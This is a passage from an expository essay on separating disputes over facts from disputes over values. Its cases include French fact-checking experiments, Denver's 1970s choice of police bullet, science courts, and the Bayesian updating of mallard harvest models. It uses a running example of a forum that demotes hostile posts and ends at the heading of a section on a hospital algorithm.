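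Most worryingly, a correction may strengthen the mistake. When Douenne and Fabre told people that the tax would favour poorer households, those who had most misjudged their own gains became 13 points more likely to think the opposite. This "backfire effect" doesn't seem to be common. *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) reviews the earlier evidence. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found backfire effects for beliefs about weapons in Iraq and vaccine safety, but later researchers found none, even on contested subjects such as gun control and capital punishment. The women in the Mozambique survey also accepted a correction readily, though nobody's political loyalties depended on it.

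### When people learn the facts and vote the same way

Barrera and colleagues found that correcting voters' beliefs worked well but didn't change their votes. In March 2017, a month before the first round of the French presidential election, they recruited 2,480 people from regions with strong support for the far right and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read misleading claims about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. Another read official figures on the same subjects, a third read the claims followed by the figures, and the fourth read nothing. For example, Le Pen had said that 99 per cent of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men. The United Nations refugee agency put the share of men among those crossing the Mediterranean at 58 per cent.

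Most people who saw the official figures learned them and trusted them more than Le Pen's. But Le Pen's claims raised the share who intended to vote for her by 5 points, whether or not people then saw the official figures. Seeing only the official figures didn't reduce her support, and raised it by 5 points among people who had initially overestimated immigrant unemployment.

The corrections had slightly more effect on people's views about immigration. Le Pen argued that refugees come for economic reasons and not for safety. Reading her claims alone raised agreement with this by 13 points, and reading them with the official figures raised it by 7. People who read only her claims were also 5 points more likely to agree with her on immigration policy as a whole than those who read nothing. People who saw both the claims and the figures didn't differ significantly from those who read nothing.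 The figures on their own changed neither view.

Barrera and colleagues' main explanation is that any text about immigration, true or false, reminds voters of the subject and makes it count for more when they choose a candidate. Accurate figures would then correct beliefs that had favoured Le Pen but also draw attention to her main issue. In support of this, among people with the same factual knowledge at the end, those who had read the figures showed more support for Le Pen. A developer who shows raters facts before asking for their judgments could cause a similar shift. A page of statistics about abuse might correct Ben's forecast and also lead him to care less about lost reach.

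The French voters and the French taxpayers also had different kinds of beliefs. The taxpayers' belief about whether a tax would cost them money was a causal belief about the policy they were judging. The voters' belief was about the share of men among refugees, and a voter could learn the correct figure without any reason to expect something different from a Le Pen presidency. A developer should therefore ask people what they think the action itself would cause, since their general knowledge of the subject may have little to do with their verdict.

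Useful information may not reach the people who need it. Barrera and colleagues describe an experiment in which free information reduced partisan errors, but charging as little as fifty cents could lead people to go without it. If forum users had to look up the trial results themselves, the time it takes could deter them in a similar way.

The platform could learn more by showing the results to a random half of its users and comparing their forecasts and votes with everyone else's. If the results change both, the votes probably depended on the forecasts, as Ben's did. If the results change the forecasts but not the votes, the votes depend on something else, perhaps a value such as Cara's concern for reach. If the forecasts stay the same, users may distrust the platform, may already have been very sure, or may be defending a position. To help distinguish these explanations, the platform could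 ask users before the trial how sure they are, whom they would trust to run it, and what result would change their minds.

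## Public disputes in which facts and values were judged separately

In the bail and tax surveys, the same people supplied both the beliefs and the judgments, so motivated reasoning could shape what they said they believed. A public body can reduce this risk by asking officials who answer to voters what a policy should achieve, and asking specialists to estimate what each option would do. Denver tried this in the 1970s, during an argument about which bullets its police should carry.

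### Choosing a bullet in Denver

In 1974 Denver's police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they thought too often failed to stop a wounded person from shooting back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which supporters said flattened on impact and so would stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and other opponents replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. A bill from that year, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library, 1974), would have banned the police from using them.

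Police forces across the country were considering the same change, and people disagreed about the facts. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, some medical examiners saw no difference between the wounds from different bullets, but few people knew of this opinion or accepted it.

The dispute over police bullets seemed to be between people who cared most about police officers and people who cared most about anyone the police might shoot. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman studied the dispute and helped to end it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts their work and quotes their 1976 article in Science. In their view, both sides were arguing for or against particular bullets without separating what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. As a result, policymakers were making judgments about ballistics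 and ballistics experts were making judgments about policy, and both groups did so poorly.

Hammond and Adelman first found out from the policymakers what mattered to them in a bullet. There were three things: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. They defined stopping effectiveness as the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. In effect, the score was:

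score of a bullet = stopping effectiveness − serious injury − danger to bystanders

The ratings have to be on a common scale, or whichever feature has the largest numbers will dominate the score.

According to the experts' ratings, a bullet could stop people better and also injure them less, contrary to the assumption that had made the two sides look irreconcilable. Serious injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly, because both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates, but stopping effectiveness depends heavily on the width of the entry wound. The calculation led to a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three counts and less likely to cause injury than the one the chief had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police were using it by 1976.

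### What the weights contributed

An invented example shows how the right option can end a dispute about weights. Suppose the police count effectiveness three times as heavily as each harm, and their opponents count each harm three times as heavily as effectiveness:

| Bullet | Effectiveness | Injury | Danger to bystanders | Police score | Equal-weight score | Opponents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
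| Standard | 30 | 60 | 55 | −25 | −85 | −315 |
| Chief's choice | 70 | 80 | 75 | 55 | −85 | −395 |
| Third bullet | 60 | 40 | 35 | 105 | −15 | −165 |

If only the first two bullets are available, the police prefer the chief's choice, their opponents prefer the standard bullet, and equal weights produce a tie. When the third bullet is added, everyone prefers it. The police would return to the chief's choice only if they gave effectiveness more than eight times the weight of each harm.

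Similarly, Dawes notes that only eight of the real bullets were serious candidates. Each of the others was worse than some rival on effectiveness or harm and no better on the other. Any set of weights would have picked one of the eight, so the experts' ratings had ruled out the rest before anyone settled the weights.

Choosing among the eight was still a question of values. Dawes defends equal weights by citing five prediction studies in which a formula that weighted every feature equally did better than the average human judge. In one, which involved predicting how university staff would later rate their graduate students, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the average judge's. The predictions in these studies could be checked against a correct answer, but no later event could show how much a bystander's safety ought to count against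 an officer's.

Dawes also points out that moderate changes in the weights often make little difference. If two features are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double. But the weights matter more when the features are negatively correlated, as effectiveness and safety had to be among the eight bullets, because any bullet that was both less effective and more harmful than another would have been ruled out. If effectiveness and safety have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the two scores falls to zero.

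Equal weights also favored one side. Injury and danger to bystanders were nearly the same measurement, so counting both gave harm about twice the influence of effectiveness. A list with a single entry for harm would have given the two equal influence. Splitting a cost in two had a similar effect on the people judging cars, but in Denver the effect came from the formula and not from a change in anyone's judgement.

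A single case can't show how often this procedure works. Denver had no comparison group, and the council might have accepted any reasonable compromise that outsiders proposed. The choice was also unusually easy because the new bullet improved on the old one in every respect, and many disputes have no such option. The case does show that a dispute that looks moral can rest partly on a factual assumption, and that asking about facts and values separately can expose that assumption.

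The council's acceptance also does not show that the experts rated the bullets correctly. To check that, someone would have to compare the ratings with what happened in later shootings, much as the agency that sets American duck-hunting rules compares its forecasts with results every year.

### Making experts' claims testable

In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1981), the sociologist Allan Mazur discusses the many disputes in which experts have already taken sides. He adapted the chapter from an article with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. He argues that people only have to remove blatant value judgments from a factual statement. It can still contain values that all sides share or that are too subtle to affect the decision. How many cancers a nuclear power station will cause each year is a factual question in this sense, while how many are acceptable in exchange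 for its electricity is a question of values.

Mazur sees a greater difficulty in how experts often word their claims so that nobody can refute them. He imagines an opponent of apple juice who says drinking five gallons a year is harmful. To reject this claim, judges would need evidence that the juice has no effect on any form of illness or death. At most they could report that nobody had found any harm, and the public might take this as a reason for doubt.

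A study can put an upper limit on how common a harm is, but it can't show that the harm never occurs. If a harm affects each person independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A study of 3,000 juice drinkers that found no cases would be good evidence against a harm that affects more than 1 in 1,000 people, but not against one that affects 1 in 100,000. Judges can test a claim about a harm only if it states a rate, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough to ignore.

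Vague wording causes similar trouble. Mazur cites a scientist's claim that a fleet of supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which would be true of even the smallest reduction. More precise wording can mislead too. Suppose a scientist claims that radiation causes "significantly" more colon cancers, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. A study with a figure of 6 percent would count against the claim, although it would be some evidence for it. Mazur doesn't think that experts usually word claims this way to deceive people. An expert with few resources who challenges an established position is under pressure to avoid claims that opponents can easily attack.

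The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in 1967. Opposing experts would argue over disputed facts before judges with scientific training, who would report on the facts and leave the policy to others. Before the hearing, a referee would collect each side's factual claims, find out which ones both sides accepted, and help the sides reword the rest so that evidence could confirm or refute them. The referee could not force anyone to cooperate.

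Mazur tested the referee's role in a real dispute. Citizens in New York State and Minnesota were opposing new high-voltage power lines, partly because they feared the electromagnetic fields. He wrote to Marino and Becker, the lines' main scientific critics, and to four experts who considered the fields safe. In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that the fields could affect people biologically, that they were likely to do so, and that nobody could show that any such effect was harmless. Most of the other experts objected that nobody could test these claims.

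The revised list was much better. It predicted that people who spent as little as five years in the field of a 765-kilovolt line would differ from others in growth, stress, behaviour and the working of the heart and nervous system. It named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third said it was still almost impossible to judge, partly because the measures were only examples and the critics could always propose another. The fourth didn't comment.

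The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not think this. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

But the experts who thought the lines safe then refused to debate. One objected that an adversarial hearing was unscientific, another that it might give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve, and another that it might "go wrong". Mazur concludes that such controversies are mainly about political goals, and that people have little reason to join a debate that is more likely to help the other side. He still thinks a trustworthy report on the facts would help undecided members of the public.

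This tested only the referee, with six experts, and Mazur later wrote it up with the two experts from one side. The test suggests that hostile experts can agree on what they disagree about. It also suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on volunteers for such an exercise, because a company that already sells a product may see only risks in a public test of whether the product does harm.

Knowing whether the power lines' electromagnetic fields were safe would not have settled the dispute, because farmers also objected to the companies' use of legal powers to force them to sell land, and some opponents distrusted the companies and elected officials.

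### How much evidence is enough

Denver and the science court both leave the facts to experts, assuming that experts can judge them without bringing in their own values. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

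Expected utility makes the point exact. If p is the probability that a hypothesis is true, and a correct decision costs nothing, acting on the hypothesis is worthwhile when

p > cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the drug should be sold only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.999. If selling a faulty buckle is four times as bad as throwing away a sound one, the probability that the buckle is sound only has to exceed 0.8.

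The same calculation applies on the forum. Suppose demotion either raises the chance of civility by 0.3 or does nothing. Ana gains 20 points if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't, so she should want the platform to go ahead when the chance that it works is above 1/3. A user who subtracts 20 points for lost reach gains 10 or loses 20, and should want this only when the chance is above 2/3. If they agree from the evidence that the chance is one half, that is high enough for Ana but too low for the other user. An analyst who reports only that demotion "works" has decided for both of them how strong the evidence needs to be.

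One answer is that the analyst should report the probability and let each user decide. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of 0.5 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. He is right, but the report is still useful because users can apply their own thresholds to the probability instead of relying on a verdict that uses someone else's. An error of a few points would also change the decision only for users whose thresholds are close to the reported number.

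A more serious difficulty arises when values influence the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the example of a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of scientists re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting too few tumours makes dioxin look safer and weakens regulation, while counting too many leads to needless regulation. Maine relaxed its water-quality standards with the help of an industry-sponsored re-examination.

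Scientists could mark each slide as uncertain, but Douglas argues that they often can't carry the uncertainty through to the final result because they don't know how large it is. For example, studies of rare cancers rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and nobody knows exactly how often. She accepts that values and evidence are different, and that wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe it is. But she claims that scientists have to consider the consequences of error when the evidence leaves them a choice.

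People who label data for an AI system face choices like those of the scientists with the slides. Suppose that before the platform's trial, 100 posts in every 1,000 are openly hostile and 40 are merely sarcastic, and that after demotion the figures are 80 and 70. Hostility has fallen by 20 per cent if labellers count only open hostility, but has risen by about 7 per cent if they also count sarcasm, so Ana and Ben could both claim that the trial had proved them right.

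### Words that describe and judge

Better data can't settle whether sarcasm is hostile, because "hostile" both describes a post and criticises it. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, makes this argument about the word "violent". Calling a little boy violent usually criticises him, and probably his parents. A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and then say that the word is purely factual, but people drew up that definition because they care about violence. A score would be useless to them unless they knew whether it was high or low, and whether that was bad. Dupré concludes that there is no sharp line between facts and values in the matters people care about most.

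The philosopher Hilary Putnam also rejected a strict dichotomy between facts and values. Winsberg (2024) notes in *Managing Values in Science* that Putnam complained people often took him to mean the two don't differ at all, which he had never said.

"Serious injury" is a term of this kind, and Denver's policymakers had to rely on it. So is "bystander", if people disagree about whether a suspect's companion counts as one. Even the exact definition of "stopping effectiveness" reflects a decision to focus on whether the person shot can return fire. The bullets might have ranked differently under a definition that also covered knife attacks.

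These examples show that values enter when people choose the questions, but not that experts have to share those values to answer them. An expert who would rather the police carried no guns could still measure how far a bullet penetrates. Denver's procedure required only this separation between choosing the questions and answering them, provided everyone could see and dispute the definitions.

### Declaring the judgments that remain

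Rudner proposes a different idea of objectivity, in which scientists are precise about the value judgments they make, rather than concluding that science is hopelessly subjective. A proposal that Winsberg calls "transparency plus backtracking" puts this into practice by having scientists disclose the values behind their choices of method, so that other people can work out whether they would have reached the same conclusion with their own values.

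Winsberg thinks that judging facts separately from values is impossible in practice. If someone asks whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives, the answer depends on an estimate of when the truck will arrive and on how bad a collision would be, and the person answering may find it very hard to say how much each contributed. The relevant values also cover every later consequence. A belt buckle failure is embarrassing in a classroom but can be fatal on a mountain, so a client could not give an engineer a single number for how bad a faulty buckle is.

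This is a strong argument against a complete list of values, but Mazur's standard doesn't require one. A developer can leave out a judgment if no reasonable alternative would change the decision, and can test this by trying the alternatives. In the invented example of the three bullets, experts might disagree about what counts as a serious injury or a danger to bystanders. Even if they had rated the third bullet up to 25 points too low on both harms, both sides would still prefer it. But the test can't cover judgments nobody has noticed. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored a different approach, in which scientists involve stakeholders directly in choices of method. A later section covers attempts to build causal models this way.

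For the forum, the platform would have to state how it defines hostility, who labelled the posts, and whether the result changes if sarcasm counts as hostility. It would also have to publish the list of outcomes it scores, because listing two versions of the same harm can double its influence, as in Denver. It should report the estimated gain in civility as a range of probabilities instead of just stating that demotion works.

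The burden of proof also matters. If the platform demotes posts until somebody shows that demotion has no benefit, its critics, like the judges in the apple juice case, can never succeed. The platform could instead state before the trial how large the trial will be and what result would end the policy. A gain in civility of less than 0.1 would be a natural choice, because below that point even Ana would vote against demotion.

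## Duck-hunting rules and the value of settling a causal dispute

A forum that states in advance what result would end its policy also needs a rule for revising people's forecasts as results come in. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used such a rule for duck hunting since 1995, in a programme called adaptive harvest management. The Service starts with rival forecasts and checks them against a count of the ducks each spring, whereas Denver's council relied on a single set of expert ratings when it chose a bullet.

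### Two disputes and four models

The programme has focused mainly on the mallards that breed in the middle of North America. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, describe two disputes about these birds. The first is whether hunting deaths are "additive" or "compensatory". They are additive if they come on top of the deaths that would have happened anyway, and compensatory if fewer ducks then die of other causes, so that hunting does little to reduce the number alive in spring.

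The second dispute is about crowding. Mallards breed less successfully when there are more of them, but managers did not know how much less. The stronger this effect is, the faster a population will recover after hunters have reduced it.

Pairing each side of the first dispute with each side of the second gives four models. The model with additive deaths and weak crowding effects leads to the most cautious hunting rules, and the model with compensatory deaths and strong crowding effects leads to the most generous. In 1995 the Service gave each model a probability, or weight, of 0.25.

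The Service wrote down its objective separately. It aimed for the largest total harvest over the long term, but a harvested duck counted for less the further the population was likely to fall below the goal in the North American Waterfowl Management Plan. The Service also limited itself to a few packages of season lengths and bag limits, ranging from "liberal" to a closed season. A computer then works out which package has the highest expected value for any number of mallards, any number of the prairie ponds where they breed, and any set of weights. A manager who doubts that hunting deaths are additive can argue about the weights, while one who thinks the Service should keep more ducks alive can argue about the objective.

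### Checking the forecasts against the count

Every year, each model predicts the size of the next spring's population. Once the count is in, the Service updates the weights with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

new weight of a model = old weight × P(count | model) / sum over all models of [old weight × P(count | model)]

P(count | model) is the probability of the observed count under that model. In 1999, of the two models with additive deaths, the one with strong crowding effects had a weight of 61 per cent and the one with weak crowding effects had 38 per cent. The change in their weights implies that the 2000 count was about 7.4 times as probable under the first model as under the second. The first model's new weight was therefore 0.61 × 7.4 / (0.61 × 7.4 + 0.38), or about 92 per cent. The two compensatory models had less than 1 per cent between them, so they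 hardly affect the sum.

Adding up the weights of the models on each side shows how the two disputes seemed to stand. The figures for 1996 to 2000 come from Johnson and colleagues, and those for 2007 from Johnson and Boomer, in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2007 Hunting Season*:

| Year | Weight on additive deaths | Weight on weak crowding effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 1996 | over 99.9% | 35% |
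| 1997 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 1998 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1999 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 2000 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% |

By these figures, a single count in 1996 had nearly settled an argument that had gone on for years, but eleven years later Johnson and Boomer called the evidence on the same question "equivocal". The weights had also shifted from one side of the crowding question to the other.

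### Why the weights moved so far

This was probably due more to the calculation than to the ducks. Johnson and colleagues explain that the early formula allowed for errors in counting ducks and ponds and in estimating the share of ducks that hunters took, but treated the equations for survival and breeding as exact. When a model's margin of error is set too small, any count that differs from its forecast looks almost impossible, and the model loses weight too fast. Johnson and colleagues expected the weights to move more slowly once the Service included the missing errors.

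The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) corrected the models for bias and extended the updating rule to account for all the error in their predictions. The 2007 weights come from these revised models, starting again from equal weights in 1995. Under the revised models, weak crowding effects had more weight for most of the period, so the change since 2000 comes mainly from the revisions rather than from seven more years of data.

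The weights also measure only how well each model predicts compared with the others. All four revised models predicted too few mallards for 1999, which Johnson and Boomer took as a possible sign that something important was missing from all of them. Such an omission can't show up in the weights, because they always add up to one.

The forum example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the platform gives equal weight to Ana's model, in which 80 per cent of discussions are civil after demotion, and Ben's, in which 50 per cent are. The true figure is 65 per cent, and a trial finds 650 civil discussions out of 1,000. That result is very unlikely under either model, but it is about four million times more likely under Ben's than under Ana's. The platform would become practically certain that demotion does nothing and would leave the posts alone. But demotion actually produces a gain of 0.15,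 and both Ana and Ben need a gain of only 0.1 to consider it worthwhile.

The Service tightens its rules when ducks or ponds are scarce, so years with strict rules differ from other years in more than the rules. Johnson and colleagues warn that this limits how far anyone can treat the weights as evidence about the biology. A forum that demoted posts only during heated weeks would have the same problem.

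Conn and Kendall (2004), in *Evaluating mallard adaptive management models with time series*, tested the updating rule on simulated duck populations whose true model they knew. The rule sometimes gave more weight to the model with additive deaths and weak crowding effects even when another model had produced the data. When they allowed for more error in the models' predictions, the weights took longer to settle on the true model but were generally more stable. They recommended including every source of error, treating error similarly in all the models, and adding models whose equations take different forms.

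One possible reason for the bias is that the models' equations were derived in different ways. According to Johnson and colleagues, only the equations for additive deaths and for weak crowding effects were fitted entirely to data. The researchers who built the other two set some of the numbers to match ecological theory. The favoured model combines the two equations fitted entirely to data.

The 2007 weights also favoured this combination. The bias appeared in only some of the simulations, so this doesn't prove the weights wrong. But Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that they led to a more cautious hunting policy than in the programme's early years. If the weights were mistaken, hunters probably took fewer ducks than the population could have supported, which is easier to put right than a collapse in duck numbers.

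### Replacing the rivals with an estimate

In 2022 the Service stopped choosing among the four models for these mallards. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), which covers the 2025 season, describes a single model that estimates how additive hunting deaths are and how strong crowding effects are, with the uncertainty in each. Each estimate can fall anywhere between the two original positions in its dispute. The Service updates the estimates every year with new counts, hunting records and returns of numbered leg bands.

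Hunting deaths do seem to be partly additive and partly compensatory. The Service expected hunters to take 11 per cent of adult males under liberal rules, or about 14 per cent including wounded birds that nobody retrieves. Using this figure in the fitted equation lowers an adult male's estimated chance of surviving the year from 76 to about 69 per cent. The chance would fall to about 66 per cent if hunting deaths were wholly additive, and stay at 76 if they were wholly compensatory.

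The same change would have prevented the forum's mistake. If the platform had estimated the chance of civility after demotion, instead of choosing between 0.8 and 0.5, it would have arrived at 0.65. Estimation works less well when people disagree about what causes what, rather than how strong an effect is. If Ben expects demotion to cause resentment and Ana has never considered it, there is no intermediate value to estimate until someone adds resentment as a variable.

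A newer dispute is over whether hunting explains the recent fall in mallard numbers at all. The mid-continent population fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.6 million in 2024, and the calculation still led to a recommendation of liberal rules for 2025. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that many of its panellists rejected the claim that hunting rules are to blame and pointed to drought and lost wetlands. In the Service's breeding equation, a million extra ponds help breeding as much as having about 2.5 million fewer mallards competing for them, which is consistent with a large role for water. This comparison leaves out deaths from hunting, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

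Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now issues hunting limits in a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the calculations show that a change is needed, instead of writing new regulations each year. It still assesses the birds and decides on harvest levels annually. But according to the *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap* from the Wisconsin Waterfowl Association, a hunters' group, the Service is withdrawing from adaptive harvest management for lack of resources, which would leave the states to pay for their own research.

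### Disputes about the objective

Better forecasts did not produce agreement about objectives. Johnson concludes that the programme succeeded in many ways but exposed how hard it is to define objectives, and to make trade-offs when hunters shoot several kinds of duck in the same season. Johnson and Boomer saw some benefit in this, reporting that biological studies of other species were helping to focus debate on the social side of harvest policy, including its objectives.

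For example, in 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent state wildlife agencies along each migration route, asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. The Service agreed, after estimating that closures above that level weren't needed to keep the harvest sustainable. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of this population, so the threshold had to come down. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but in simulations this led to 70 per cent more closed seasons in the central part of the country. The Service chose 4.75 million instead, because that threshold kept the policy performing as before.

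Nobody had to change their view of duck biology to make either decision. The councils presumably wanted some kind of season in most years, even a poor one, which the total number of ducks harvested over decades doesn't reflect. They could add this as a separate condition and use the models to estimate how much it would reduce the total harvest.

The objectives differ for other ducks. The Service aims for 98 per cent of the largest sustainable harvest for several eastern species, and 95 per cent for scaup, a diving duck. For black ducks, the permitted harvest must also be split equally between Canada and the United States, and no count of black ducks could show that an equal split is right.

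### What a settled dispute is worth

The Service and its critics also disagreed about how much effort to put into learning. Some researchers wanted the Service to set hunting rules partly as experiments, choosing strict and liberal years to find out which model was right. Johnson and colleagues describe the Service's approach as passive, meaning that it picks the rules that look best for the harvest and learns whatever the results happen to show.

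Decision analysts settle such questions by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if a given uncertainty is resolved first. If study would reveal the truth for certain:

value of information = sum over models of [P(model) × score of the best action under that model] − score of the best action on present beliefs

The first term is what a person can expect if they learn which model is right before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose now.

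Suppose Ben comes to think that Ana's model and his own are equally likely to be right. He then puts the chance of civility under demotion at 0.65, so demotion scores 65 − 10 = 55, and leaving the posts alone scores 50. Without further study, he would vote for demotion. If he learned the truth first, he would choose demotion and score 70 if Ana's model was right, or leave the posts alone and score 50 if his own model was right. The average is 60, so the information is worth 5 points to him.

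With the same even odds, demotion scores 65 − 40 = 25 for Cara. Learning that Ana is right would raise this only to 40, still below 50. Cara leaves the posts up whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing to her, even if she is as uncertain as Ben about what demotion does.

The platform might act for Ana, Ben and Cara together, deducting their average of 20 points for lost reach. Demotion then scores 45, so without a study the platform would leave the posts alone. Learning that Ana is right would raise the score for demotion to 60. The study is again worth 5 points, but for the group its value is in not missing a policy that works, while for Ben it is in not demoting posts for nothing.

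Real studies can mislead, which makes them worth less. If a trial gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 2 points to Ben instead of 5. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing to him, because demotion would still score 52 after a discouraging result and he would still vote for it.

Two studies can also be valuable together even if neither is worth doing alone. Suppose Cara's 40 points for lost reach are an average. She subtracts 60 points if small charities lose donors because of it and 20 if they don't, and she thinks the two equally likely. A study of donations alone is worth nothing to her, because demotion would score at most 65 − 20 = 45. A trial of demotion alone is also worth nothing. But if both studies gave good news, demotion would score 80 − 20 = 60. The chance of this is one in four, so the two studies together are worth 2.5 points,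 though a platform that assessed each one separately would carry out neither.

### The price of the mallard disputes

Johnson and colleagues calculated what it would be worth to settle both mallard disputes at once, starting from equal weights. They simulated the yearly harvest in two ways: when managers knew the true model, and when they used the best single strategy for someone who would never find out. They did this for two sets of conditions. In the first, managers wanted only the largest harvest and could control it perfectly. In the second, they had the Service's actual objective and its usual packages of rules. The gains below are in mallards a year:

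| If the true model is | Gain from knowing it, harvest only | Gain from knowing it, actual objective |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory deaths, strong crowding effects | 140,000 | 0 |
| Compensatory deaths, weak crowding effects | 70,000 | 0 |
| Additive deaths, strong crowding effects | 10,000 | 0 |
| Additive deaths, weak crowding effects | 110,000 | 100,000 |

On average, knowing the truth was worth about 90,000 mallards a year under the first set of conditions and about 20,000 under the second, out of a harvest of roughly 1.6 million. Johnson and colleagues were surprised that the second figure was so low. They concluded that the passive approach should do nearly as well as the best experimental one, so the experiments some researchers wanted would have gained hunters little.

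Both cases had the same biological uncertainty, represented by the same four models with the same weights, but the value of resolving it was more than four times as high in one case as in the other. The objective and the managers' control over the harvest both changed, and the calculation doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference. It does show that causal beliefs alone aren't enough to judge which causal disputes deserve study.

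The table also shows that, under the actual objective, all of the value of settling the dispute came from the chance that deaths are additive and crowding effects weak. That was the only case in which the compromise strategy allowed too much or too little hunting for the best long-term result. A manager with money for only one study should therefore fund the one that would do the most to confirm or rule out that combination. A study that distinguished between the two compensatory models would have been good biology but would not have improved the harvest.

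These figures depend on the weights, so a rule that becomes certain too quickly also makes further checking look like a waste of money. In 2000 the Service gave additive deaths with weak crowding effects a weight of 8 per cent. With that weight, perfect knowledge would have been worth at most about 8,000 mallards a year, and a manager could reasonably have stopped paying for research. By 2007 the same combination had a weight of at least 50 per cent in the revised models.

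The Service's working group still has to make choices of this kind. Its most urgent projects for 2025 included finding out how the programme would perform if ducks were surveyed more or less often.

### Choosing which questions to ask people

AI developers have a similar problem, because people's time is limited and most of the questions a system could ask would teach it little. In reward learning, researchers call the choice of questions query selection or active learning. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on contractors' comparisons of short clips. They fitted several reward functions to the same answers, then asked about the pairs of clips on which those functions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They wrote that a system would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information.

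Settling a small disagreement can be more useful than settling a large one. A platform might be unsure whether a user subtracts 60 or 90 points for lost reach, but the user would reject demotion in either case, so asking would be pointless. Another user might subtract between 25 and 35 points, and narrowing that range could decide whether they would accept demotion.

Christiano and colleagues asked people only which behaviour they prefer, and the work on active inverse reinforcement learning described earlier also tries to learn rewards. Other AI research estimates the value of learning about consequences. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, for example, a system can work out whether an unfamiliar action is worth trying for what the system would learn from it. But the system learns by acting, not by asking people what they expect. *RENEW*, also described earlier, asks people about consequences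 to correct the system's picture of the world, which is a different task from deciding whether the next question should be about the world or about what people want.

The value-of-information formula can make that decision, because it measures both kinds of question in the same units. Suppose a new user, Eva, values civility at 100. The platform thinks it equally likely that she subtracts 10 or 40 points for lost reach, and equally likely that Ana's or Ben's model is right. On average, demotion scores 65 − 25 = 40 for her, so the platform would leave the posts alone:

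| What the platform learns before it acts for Eva | Expected score | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 |
| How much she minds lost reach | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| Whether demotion works | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 55 | 5 |

The two questions are worth the same, but asking Eva takes a minute and a trial may take months, so the platform should ask her first. If she says 40, it can skip the trial, because the result could no longer change what it does for her. If she says 10, the trial becomes worth 5 points, twice as much as before. The platform could not work any of this out from her vote alone.

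Eva's answer can be wrong too, for instance if she gives a proxy too much weight, so the platform should discount it as it would an unreliable trial. In practice, estimating how unreliable people's answers are may be harder than the rest of the calculation.

The formula also can't measure the value of resolving an uncertainty that nobody has written down. In 1999, when all four mallard models predicted too few birds, the calculation could compare the value of settling the two disputes it contained, but it gave no reason to look for whatever the models had left out. Likewise, if neither Ana nor Ben thinks of resentment, the platform will calculate that asking about it is worth nothing.

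## Building causal models with the people an AI system affects

People who live with a system's effects often know about causes that its designers have missed. For example, users whose posts the platform demotes could tell it about resentment, even if Ana and Ben never think of it. A developer can draw on this knowledge by building a causal map with the people affected. This helps most before the developer decides what the system should predict or maximise, because a cause missing at that stage can distort everything the system learns. This happened with an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

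### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

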